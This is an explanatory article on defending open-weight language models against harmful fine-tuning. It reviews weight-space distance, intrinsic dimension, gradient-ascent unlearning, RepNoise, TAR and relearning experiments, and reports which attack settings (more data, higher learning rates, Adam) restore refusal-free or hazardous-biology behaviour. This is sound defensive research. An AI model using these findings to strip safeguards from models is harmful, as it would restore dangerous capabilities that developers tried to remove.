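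### Why solutions lie close to pre-trained weights

This is partly because a pre-trained network can reuse features, the patterns it has learned to detect. A network that already detects edges and textures needs only modest changes to use them for a new task. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the internal features of models trained on the chest X-rays, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. In one early layer, two fine-tuned models scored 0.82, while two trained from scratch scored 0.009.

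Feature reuse explains only part of the benefit of pre-training. Neyshabur and colleagues also cut images into blocks and shuffled them, in some tests down to single pixels, which destroyed every recognisable shape. Networks that started from random weights then learned much more slowly, but pre-trained ones kept most of their speed. The researchers attribute this to simpler statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values. Pre-trained weights can therefore give an attacker a head start even when the new task has little visible connection with the old one.

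The number of weights also matters. On the two-weight map, the harmful task fixed only w₁, which left a line of solutions. A fine-tuning set of a thousand examples likewise imposes few constraints compared with the billions of weights in a language model, so an enormous number of weight combinations satisfy them all.

Intrinsic dimension is a way to measure how few adjustments a task needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models through a small number of adjustable values, d. Their basic formula is

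θ = θ₀ + P(z),

where θ₀ is the pre-trained model, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that turns them into a change in all the weights. They searched for the smallest d that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning scored 85%, for example, the restricted version had to score 76.5%.

The intrinsic dimension was often surprisingly small. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 numbers to learn to recognise paraphrases from about 3,700 examples, and 774 for a similar task with 363,000 examples. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks fell steadily as pre-training continued. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.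 Both trends suggest that better pre-training makes later fine-tuning easier, including for harmful purposes.

Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions an attacker needs, so even when it is low, the distance to travel along those directions can still be far. On the two-weight map, the intrinsic dimension is 1 from both (0, 0) and (−10, 0), because almost any straight line through either point crosses the harmful valley. But the valley is much farther from (−10, 0).

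The theory of very wide networks gives a more direct reason for short distances. For small changes in the weights, a network's outputs are approximately linear:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀),

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Suppose the outputs on the training examples have to change by r. If the examples impose independent constraints, some change in the weights of length at most ‖r‖/s will achieve this, where s is the smallest singular value of J. When each output depends on more weights, each weight can usually move less. If an output is simply the sum of N weights and has to rise by 1, every weight can rise by 1/N. The total distance is then 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.01 for 10,000.

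In sufficiently wide networks, with suitable scaling, training moves the weights so little that the linear approximation stays accurate. If the approximation were exact and the loss were the squared error, plain gradient descent would end at the perfect solution nearest the starting weights, so it would move the weights no farther than necessary. Real language models are not infinitely wide, and their features change during training. The halfway point between the two clip-art models shows that practical training can end farther from the starting weights than necessary.

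### From ordinary tasks to harmful ones

Image classes, paraphrases and school mathematics are all harmless, so these results apply to harmful tasks only if those tasks require similar changes to the weights. This is most plausible for attacks that remove refusals, because the model can already answer and the attacker only has to change when it does.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, applied the intrinsic-dimension experiment to harmful fine-tuning. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with a very restricted form of LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added change. The change to each weight matrix was BAᵀ, where A was a random vector that stayed fixed and only B was trained. For all eight random choices of A, more than 65% of the resulting model's answers to malicious requests were classed as harmful.

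The weight changes from the eight runs were almost perpendicular to one another, which was nearly certain in advance because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The attack's success in all eight runs is more informative, but the restriction still left plenty of freedom. If the attack covered every linear layer, as in the main experiments, the B vectors contained about 1.4 million trainable numbers, far more than the few hundred that RoBERTa-Large needed.

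Attacks that teach a model something it never learned may have to move the weights farther. In the ResNet-50 experiments, fine-tuning moved the weights farthest for chest X-rays and sketches, which look least like ImageNet photographs. Aghajanyan and colleagues found higher intrinsic dimensions for harder language tasks. None of these experiments tested a model whose developer had removed all material on a dangerous subject before pre-training. To teach such a model that subject, an attacker might need many more examples and a larger change to the weights than any of these experiments required.

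All of these measurements also start from weights that nobody had deliberately moved away from a solution. They show that the original model usually has solutions nearby, but a defender could in principle make the attacker start from different weights.

### Defences that limit distance travelled

Some defences try to keep the model close to its safe starting point during fine-tuning, rather than moving the released weights away from a harmful optimum. A company can do this when it fine-tunes models for its customers on its own computers, but the approach does not work for released weights, because an attacker can remove the restriction.

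Lisa, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, limits how far the weights drift from the aligned model, the version trained to refuse harmful requests. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), originally designed to help networks retain old tasks, also discourages this drift. Lu and colleagues group both as limits on L2 distance, but the original EWC penalises changes most heavily in the weights that matter most to the old task.

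Lu and colleagues tested whether keeping a model close to its aligned weights keeps it safe. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 600 steps on 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, and added a penalty on the L2 distance from the aligned model. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 unseen malicious requests that a separate classifier judges harmful. Between steps 60 and 600, the score rose from 8 to 73, although the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88.

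For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on 500 harmless examples from SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. This moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit loose enough to permit that run would also have permitted the harmful one.

One weakness of the comparison is that only the harmful run had a distance penalty. With the same penalty, the harmless run might have learned to classify reviews without moving the model as far. The penalty also discouraged distance without setting a limit on it. A strict limit well below 0.88 might have blocked the attack, but the experiment cannot show whether useful fine-tuning would still have worked under that limit. Lu and colleagues also do not say whether they measured distance in the LoRA parameters themselves or in the resulting changes to the full weights, so 0.88 is hard to compare with distances from other experiments.

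Even so, the rise from 8 to 73 is strong evidence against using distance as a measure of safety. Two models almost equally far from the same aligned model differed greatly in how often they answered malicious requests.

Lisa did reduce harm in broader tests by researchers promoting a rival defence, but not enough to keep the model safe. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful and the rest came from one of four ordinary tasks, the average harmful score was 52 with Lisa and 71 without a defence. Lisa did better in their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, where the scores averaged 35 and 69 across several proportions of harmful data. The rival defence, which fixes the model's final internal state on a few dangerous requests, scored about 6 in both sets of tests.

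A sufficiently strict distance limit can guarantee safety, but the available guarantee is too weak to be useful. Chen, Dong and colleagues prove one for a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights. If its average safety score is p before fine-tuning, the average afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where d is the distance travelled and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With their figures for Qwen2.5-7B, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved about 0.004. A single Adam step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move a model of that size about 200 times as far.

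## Gradient ascent on harmful data and how quickly its effect is undone

A defender who wants attackers to start from worse weights can run the attackers' own training in reverse. Gradient ascent uses the same kind of harmful examples as a fine-tuning attack, but it adds the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η∇ℓ(θₜ)

For a language model, each example is a harmful question with a harmful answer. The defender computes the probability the model gives each word of the answer, then changes the weights to lower those probabilities. The defender repeats this over many examples before releasing the model.

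On the two-weight map, ascent increases the distance to the harmful optimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step from (0, 0) multiplies the gap to the valley floor by 1.1. After 16 steps, the model is at about (−10.8, 0). An attacker with the same learning rate then needs 47 steps to reach the harmful strip instead of 33, so the defender's 16 steps add 14 to the attack.

### Why ascent ruins the model unless something stops it

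The loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Ordinary training lowers the loss towards its minimum of zero, reached when p = 1, whereas gradient ascent raises it, and it has no maximum. The loss is 2.3 when p is a tenth and 13.8 when p is a millionth. A model that chose at random among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.4. Ascent can push the loss well above that, so that the model gives the correct token a much lower probability than random guessing would.

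The gradient also doesn't shrink as ascent continues. A model computes a score for each possible next word, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct word's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, so the slope shrinks to zero, but ascent lowers p towards 0, so the slope grows towards 1 and stays there. Harmful answers also consist mostly of ordinary English, so making them ever less probable damages the model's ability to write any text.

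One way to keep the loss from diverging during gradient ascent is to cap it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) used ascent to make image classifiers forget photographs, and capped the loss at chance level, which is ln 10, or about 2.3, for ten classes.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues instead add a term that protects harmless performance. They write ℓ_ascent for the average loss on harmful question-and-answer pairs and ℓ_stability for the average loss on harmless ones. The defender then minimises

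ℓ_adversarial = ℓ_stability − β·ℓ_ascent,

where β sets how much weight the harmful examples get. The minus sign turns minimisation into ascent on the harmful part, while the first term pulls the model back towards good performance on the harmless part.

This combined loss still has no lower limit, because ℓ_ascent can rise indefinitely. With β = 0.1, a rise of 10 in the harmful loss outweighs any rise of less than 1 in the harmless loss. The defender therefore has to choose β and the length of training carefully. ℓ_stability also protects only the abilities that the harmless examples exercise.

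### Ascent maximises loss, not distance

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues dismiss the distance proposal partly because of results with gradient ascent, which they describe as explicitly designed to maximise weight distance. They cite two works in which it proved ineffective, but neither work aimed to maximise weight distance or reported how far gradient ascent moved the weights.

One of the two, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, includes a small demonstration of the combined loss in its appendix, using Llama-2-7b-chat and β = 0.1. The harmful examples were 300 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, and the harmless ones were the model's own refusals of the same questions. After one pass through the data, Rosati and his co-authors attacked the model with the same 300 harmful pairs. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to 80 other questions on a scale from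 1 to 5. After 75 attack steps, the average was 1.22, the same as the original model's score before any attack.

That is a modest success, but it came from the model losing coherence. By step 50 of the attack, it was answering with strings of disconnected words, which GPT-4 rated as harmless. The defended model also failed to learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data. The paper warns that one short attack is not enough to establish either strong or weak resistance. It also reports that learning rates above 8 × 10⁻⁵ produced harmful behaviour, and concludes that the combined loss is not a viable baseline for future benchmarks.

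The other cited work is by Golatkar and colleagues, who used ascent only as a baseline to compare with their own forgetting methods. They describe its aim as damaging the features that identify the forgotten images. Distance does appear in their theory, but they want less of it. In one version, an upper bound on the information left in the weights is

½ (h − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − w′),

averaged over random seeds. Here h stands for the weights after the forgetting procedure, w′ for the weights of a network trained without the forgotten images, and Σ for the covariance of random noise that the procedure adds. The bound shrinks as h gets closer to w′, so their ideal is to land on one particular kind of model rather than to get as far as possible from another.

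Gradient ascent is a poor way to move a model far in weight space. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so following it can ruin performance on the harmful examples after only a small displacement. A defender who wanted distance itself would look for directions in which the loss hardly changes. The two cited works therefore provide evidence on whether a high starting loss protects a model, but not on whether a large distance would.

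### The RepNoise experiment

RepNoise grew out of the combined loss. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues argue that a model can make harmful answers improbable while its internal activations still contain everything needed to produce them. They therefore add a third term:

ℓ_RepNoise = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random draws from a normal distribution, and α sets its weight. In theory the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. In practice the method uses maximum mean discrepancy instead, which can compare two sets of samples directly, and applies it at each layer of the network.

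The RepNoise paper tested gradient ascent alone, the combined loss and full RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat. The attacks fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. A separate classifier then scored the model's answers, giving higher scores to more harmful ones.

| Attack | Undefended | Gradient ascent | Combined loss | RepNoise | Random weights |
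|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 pairs at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 pairs at 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 pairs at 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 pairs at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 pairs at 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 pairs at 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

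Gradient ascent and the combined loss slowed the weakest attack, which used 1,000 pairs at the lowest learning rate. Harmfulness reached 0.38 after ascent and 0.26 with the combined loss, compared with 0.47 without a defence. With 10,000 pairs, the benefit almost disappeared at every learning rate. Ascent alone also raised the released model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.24 before any attack.

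A second experiment trained the models to continue toxic text. The attack used 351 examples, four passes through the data and the same three learning rates. Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the results.

| Attack | Undefended | Gradient ascent | Combined loss | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
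| Learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The combined loss appeared to give perfect protection at the lowest learning rate but gave none at twice that rate. A defender who had tested only the lowest rate would have published a model that anyone could break by doubling the rate.

### The randomly initialised control

The last column of the first table comes from a network of the same design that started with random weights. After training on 10,000 harmful pairs, it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than any other model in the experiment. Taken at face value, this result would mean that pre-training gives an attacker no advantage.

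Rosati, Wehner and colleagues discount the control because they think a large enough fine-tuning set makes a model mimic the harmful text in it. This is plausible, since 10,000 short answers are enough to teach a network to repeat phrases that the classifier scores as harmful, but too few to teach it English and a range of criminal skills.

Their explanation also limits what the other columns can show. If a model can score 0.86 through mimicry, a score of 0.74 after ascent doesn't prove that the attacker has recovered a competent model. The model might produce harmful-sounding text while retaining some of the damage from ascent. Settling this would have required measuring how useful the answers were, as well as how harmful they sounded. The control can't settle the distance question either, for the same reason. Random weights presumably lie far from any competent harmful model, and the scores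 don't show whether training produced one.

### Why the harmful behaviour comes back

According to the researchers, recovery is quick because ascent and the combined loss leave the model's representations of harmful text intact. A representation here is the pattern of activations that a text produces inside the network. If the early and middle layers still process harmful text as before, an attacker only has to repair the last few layers.

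The researchers fine-tuned the undefended model on harmful data and measured the L2 distance between its weights and those of each defended model, layer by layer. The distance was largest in the last layers for the combined loss and more evenly spread for RepNoise. This is the closest their paper comes to measuring distance to the harmful optimum, but it covers only one harmful model, and they used it to analyse the defences afterwards rather than as a training goal.

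They also measured, for each layer, how probable the model would make harmful text if that layer were the last. The combined loss lowered this probability mainly near the end of the network, whereas RepNoise lowered it throughout.

Another test used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a question is harmful. Probes were significantly less accurate on RepNoise models than on undefended models or those trained with the combined loss. Attacking an undefended model did not make the probes more accurate, which suggests that harmful fine-tuning mostly uses information the model already has. But these probes measure whether the model can recognise harmful questions, which it also needs to do to refuse them. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to answer them.

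The most direct test was to apply RepNoise while keeping some layers fixed. When the first ten or so layers were fixed, the defence failed completely, with harmfulness scores of 0.72 to 0.73. Fixing the middle layers let two of three attacks succeed, and fixing the last dozen made almost no difference. However, one attack reached 0.67 when only the final layer was fixed, compared with 0.13 when the eleven layers before it were fixed too. The results may therefore vary a good deal between runs, but the contrast between early and late layers is too large to dismiss.

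On this account, how a weight change is distributed across layers matters more than its total length. This also explains why training on the combined loss can so easily raise the harmful loss to a very high value. Changes to the last layers alone are enough to stop the model from producing the harmful text, and later to make it resume.

### Relearning after ascent in image classifiers

Golatkar and colleagues had found a similar gap between what a network outputs and what remains in its weights. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and on a set of ten celebrities' faces. To make the classifiers forget either a whole class or 100 images from one class, they made ten passes through the full training data, reversing the gradient on those images and training normally on the rest.

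When the target was a whole class, ascent left the classifiers getting every forgotten image wrong and every retained training image right. But the researchers got the same 100% error on the forgotten class by just replacing the part of the final layer that recognised it with random numbers, which leaves all the earlier layers untouched.

When the target was 100 images, the error on those images stayed at 0% after gradient ascent, whereas classifiers retrained without them got 15% of the faces and 19% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. The network probably still classified the images correctly because normal training continued on other images of the same class.

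Golatkar and colleagues used the retrained classifiers as their standard for forgetting. A network that has never seen a particular photograph of someone will often still recognise them, so an error of 100% on the photograph would be too high and could even reveal which images somebody had tried to remove. Golatkar and colleagues call this problem the Streisand effect and demonstrated it with a baseline that assigned random labels to the forgotten images.

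To measure relearning, the researchers trained each network again on the full dataset at a learning rate of 0.01 and recorded the first pass in which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. They plot the times rather than listing them. Networks that had undergone gradient ascent recovered quickly, as did those from all the other baselines. The researchers' own methods add noise to the weights that matter for the forgotten images but not for the others. Networks treated this way took longer to recover, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the images, but they also made more mistakes on new images. When the networks were made to forget 100 faces, their test error was about 14%, compared with 10% for a network retrained without those faces.

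The cap on the loss made this ascent gentle. An uncapped version might have delayed relearning for longer, but it might also have badly damaged the network.

### Relearning hazardous knowledge in 2026

The most thorough comparison so far is by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, who tested ten earlier defences by trying to restore hazardous biological knowledge to language models. For each defence, they varied the learning rate, ran the attack with three random seeds and counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions, passed 60%.

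GradDiff, short for gradient difference, is the combined loss under another name, with ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a restrained form of ascent. It multiplies the ascent gradient for each answer by

2rᵇ / (1 + rᵇ),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and b is a positive constant. The factor is 1 at the start and shrinks to zero as the answer becomes less probable, so NPO slows down where plain ascent would keep pushing. With b = 0.1, for example, the factor falls to 0.02 once an answer is 10²⁰ times less probable than before. For an answer of 100 words, this means that each word has become only about a third less probable on average.

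The table gives the average number of steps to 60% accuracy.

| Model | Starting accuracy | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 0.33 | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 0.28 | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 0.23 | Not reached in 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
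| TAR | 0.29 | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

GradDiff resisted fine-tuning much better at the lowest learning rate than at the highest. At the lowest rate, the GradDiff model's accuracy was still only 0.44 after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 0.60 in 93 steps. At the highest rate, the GradDiff model recovered in about 50 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at all below the lowest rate, so an attacker would have little reason to choose it.

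The mean of 223 steps needs careful interpretation, because the standard deviation is 248 and the average final accuracy is only 0.574. These figures are consistent with three runs in which one failed to recover within 510 steps and the other two recovered after about 80. A defender who tested only one run might have concluded that the model was robust, but an attacker can try again.

GradDiff raised the number of steps an attack needed from 10 to 50, measured at whichever of these learning rates gave the fastest recovery. NPO raised it to 40, RepNoise to 30 and TAR to 66. Part of this small gain comes from the models' starting accuracy. The undefended model already answered 48% of the questions correctly and had to improve by 12 percentage points, while the GradDiff model started near the 25% expected from guessing.

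The recovery times also limit how far these defences can have moved the model from a harmful optimum. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a typical Adam step moves the weights of a model this size by at most about 0.45. Two GradDiff runs apparently recovered in about 80 steps, so the unlearned weights were within about 36 of weights that pass the test. The same calculation gives about 30 for NPO, 18 for RepNoise and 8 for the undefended model. These are all upper limits, so they rule out a very large increase in distance but don't show that ascent increased it at all.

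### Why RepNoise held in one test and failed in another

RepNoise kept harmfulness at or below 0.13 in the 2024 attacks on question answering, yet it was the weakest defence in the table above. Higher learning rates can't explain the difference, since RepNoise failed at rates several times lower than any in the 2024 table. However, RepNoise originally protected refusals in a Llama 2 model, while the later test was about recovering factual knowledge in a Llama 3.1 model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds for RepNoise and TAR when the attacker's goal is harmful question answering.

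In the original paper, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had already found weaknesses in the defence. They withheld five categories of harm from it, such as crime and violence, and then attacked with those categories. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.14. But the withheld examples came from the same dataset as the others, and an attack with a different set of harmful questions broke the defence. So did attacks with more data and higher learning rates. Harmless training could also weaken it. After such training on one text-generation dataset, a weak attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the training.

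RepNoise did little damage to the model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, and the model learned harmless tasks as well as the original did. RepNoise therefore met the conditions of stability and trainability, which the combined loss in the earlier demonstration did not fully meet.

How well such defences work often depends on the attacker's choices. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four methods on image generation and image classification, and ran some further tests on language models. They changed one element of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the adaptation method or the initialisation. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the defended model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an undefended one.

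### A theorem in favour of ascent

Gradient ascent can work as intended if the goal is only to remove an example's influence. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that, for linear models and for two-layer networks with high-dimensional data, one ascent step of the right size produces approximately the kind of solution that training without the example would have reached.

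The linear case shows why. Suppose a classifier has weights w and must give each example xᵢ the label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. Long training drives the direction of the weights towards a sum of contributions from the examples:

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₙyₙxₙ,

where each λᵢ is zero or positive. An ascent step on example j subtracts a multiple of yⱼxⱼ. If the defender chooses the step size so that the multiple is λⱼ, the step removes exactly that example's contribution. In high dimensions the examples are often almost perpendicular to one another, so the classifier treats the others almost as before. In a two-layer network, the gradient of the output takes the place of xᵢ, and the cancellation is only approximate.

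This result sets a standard for forgetting but gives no lower limit on recovery time. In the linear case, an attacker who has the example can undo unlearning that meets this standard with one step of gradient descent on that example. The step adds a multiple of yⱼxⱼ to the weights, and with the right learning rate it restores the original weights exactly. The theorem also requires a single ascent step of carefully chosen size, whereas a defender who wants a high loss on harmful data keeps taking steps.

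Even a language model that had never seen the dangerous material would not be safe from retraining. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked a model that came close to this, because its developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% on WMDP-bio after about 126 steps. Models treated with unlearning methods all reached that score sooner at the same rate, but an attacker who can run a few hundred steps could still easily retrain the filtered model.

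## Experiments in which distance from the original model predicted resistance

Gradient ascent changes distance only as a side effect of raising the loss, so its failures are weak evidence against defences that aim for distance directly. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the unlearning methods that moved an image classifier farthest from the original model tended to resist relearning best. They then designed three methods to increase this distance directly, and two of them resisted relearning better than any earlier method. This is the strongest evidence for distance as a defence, although it concerns distance from the original model, not distance to the nearest solution.

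### Photographs that came back

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 photographs of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. The researchers chose atypical photographs because a network often gets these wrong unless it has trained on them, whereas it usually recognises typical ones either way.

Like Golatkar and colleagues, they used a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten photographs as their standard. It classified about half of those photographs correctly, and further training on the retain set hardly changed that figure.

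Three unlearning methods, SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabelling, seemed to match this standard, but ten passes of training on the retain set returned their accuracy on the forgotten photographs to nearly 100%. SCRUB trains the model's predictions on the forget set to differ from the original model's. Circuit Breakers does something similar with the internal activations, and Random Relabelling gives each forgotten photograph a new random label at every step.

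The recovery was hard to predict from the models' outputs. A simple membership-inference attack, which uses a model's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data, was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned a SCRUB model on new images instead of the retain set. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on the original training data moves the model back towards its original solution, which was learned partly from the forgotten photographs.

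### Displacement and barriers as predictors

If that explanation is right, a model that has moved far enough should settle somewhere else. Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights and found that SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabelling moved them comparatively little. Two more resistant methods, Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, moved them farther. Catastrophic Forgetting fine-tunes on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. L1 Sparse penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. Fine-tuning on the retain set without any such penalty did not make the model forget.

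They also tested linear mode connectivity between each unlearned model and the original. There was a barrier between the retrained model and the original, although both had started from the same random weights. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse also produced barriers, but SCRUB did not.

Very small displacements may have another weakness. Earlier researchers found that storing an unlearned language model's weights with fewer bits can bring back the lost knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding undoes the change. Their own classifiers did not recover this way.

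### Three methods built on the finding

Weight Distortion, the simplest of the three new methods, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. In a model with 11 million weights, the noise has a length of

√(11 × 10⁶) × 0.02 ≈ 66.

Weight Dist Reg (short for weight-distance regularisation) rewards distance directly. With θ₀ for the original weights and λ for the strength of the reward, the defender minimises

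ℓ_retain(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖.

The third method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), tries to raise a barrier instead. It minimises

ℓ_retain(θ) − 0.001 × ℓ((θ + θ₀)/2),

where the second loss covers both the retain set and the forget set and belongs to the model halfway between the old weights and the new ones. The method ignores this term once the loss at the midpoint exceeds 50.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg train only on the retain set. Both methods disturb the whole model, but this training preserves or repairs what the retain set covers. The model's knowledge of the forget-set photographs weakens because no training preserves or restores it.

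The table compares Weight Distortion with Catastrophic Forgetting after short and long unlearning runs. The attack consisted of fine-tuning for ten passes through the retain set. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Test images before attack | Forgotten images before attack | Test images after attack | Forgotten images after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
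| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 43.5 | 90.1 | 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

Weight Distortion worked after a single pass, whereas Catastrophic Forgetting needed 100, a third as many as the original training. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell. The attack restored some of it, but the model still ended about four percentage points below one that had barely changed. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods, with those that resisted relearning best having the lowest test accuracy.

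CBFT produced a higher barrier than the other two methods but a fairly small displacement, and it resisted relearning less well than they did on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that displacement was the more reliable predictor of resistance. CBFT did resist well on CIFAR-100. Both CBFT and Weight Dist Reg also made models more resistant when applied after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers, but TAR did not.

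The results were less clear on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. After the retain-only attack, accuracy on the forgotten images was 93% for SCRUB, 79% for Weight Distortion, 74% for Weight Dist Reg and 64% for the retrained model. But the Weight Dist Reg model had scored 84% before the attack, so it had not forgotten the images. With ResNet-34, a larger network, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that the settings, which they had copied from the smaller network, were the cause.

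Each experiment was run once, and the relearning attacks used a single learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate in the original training. A higher rate might have shortened the recovery time, as it did for the defences that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested.

### Weight decay and noise at every step

Weight Distortion adds its noise all at once. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* adds a little at each training step:

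θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ_init − η∇ℓ_retain + cη∇ℓ_forget.

Here θ_init is a set of random weights, redrawn at every step from the distribution used to initialise a network. The last term, which some versions leave out, is gradient ascent on the forget set with strength c. With α = 0.9999, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01% and adds a little noise.

The shrinking matters much more than the noise. Over 20,000 steps, about 100 passes through half of CIFAR-10, it would reduce the original weights to 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14% of their size if the gradients did not restore them. The noise is independent from step to step, so it mostly cancels out. Its accumulated standard deviation is at most √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) ≈ 0.7% of the standard deviation of freshly initialised weights. The method is in effect mainly weight decay, like Catastrophic Forgetting.

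To score resistance, the researchers fine-tune the model on the forget set for 100 passes and add up its error after each pass, minus the lowest error it could reach. Slower recovery gives a higher score. In one comparison, a retrained model scored 44.9, Random Relabelling 30.8, SCRUB 8.4 and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set 4.3.

The method using decay and noise consistently scored well on image classifiers, with a modest loss of accuracy. After unlearning a random half of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a ResNet-50 classified 90% of the retained images correctly, compared with 95% for the retrained model. Accuracy on test images was almost identical, at 49.4% and 49.5%. However, the attacks were mild, using stochastic gradient descent with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or less, at most a hundredth of the rate used to train the network.

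The advantage disappeared on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, when the attacker used Adam to restore the model's ability to produce nude images. Adding decay and noise to ESD, an existing unlearning method, reduced the share of nude images from 41% to 22% before the attack. But the resistance score fell slightly, from 538 to 524, and the relearned models produced images much like those of the original model.

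The researchers attribute this failure to Adam and call for defences designed against it. Another possible reason is that unlearning on Stable Diffusion lasted only 1,000 steps, which at α = 0.9999 shrinks the weights by less than 10%, far less than in the long classifier runs. The researchers did not report displacements for either kind of model, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### Noise followed by distillation

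In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that a model's weights matter independently of its outputs. They trained small language models on English and Korean text and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an oracle, a model of the same design, on only the English text.

The researchers then trained two students to imitate the oracle on both languages until their outputs nearly matched the oracle's. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, where the goal was to remove multiplication and division, gave the same result. Training a model to imitate one that had never learned a capability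 was therefore not enough to remove that capability.

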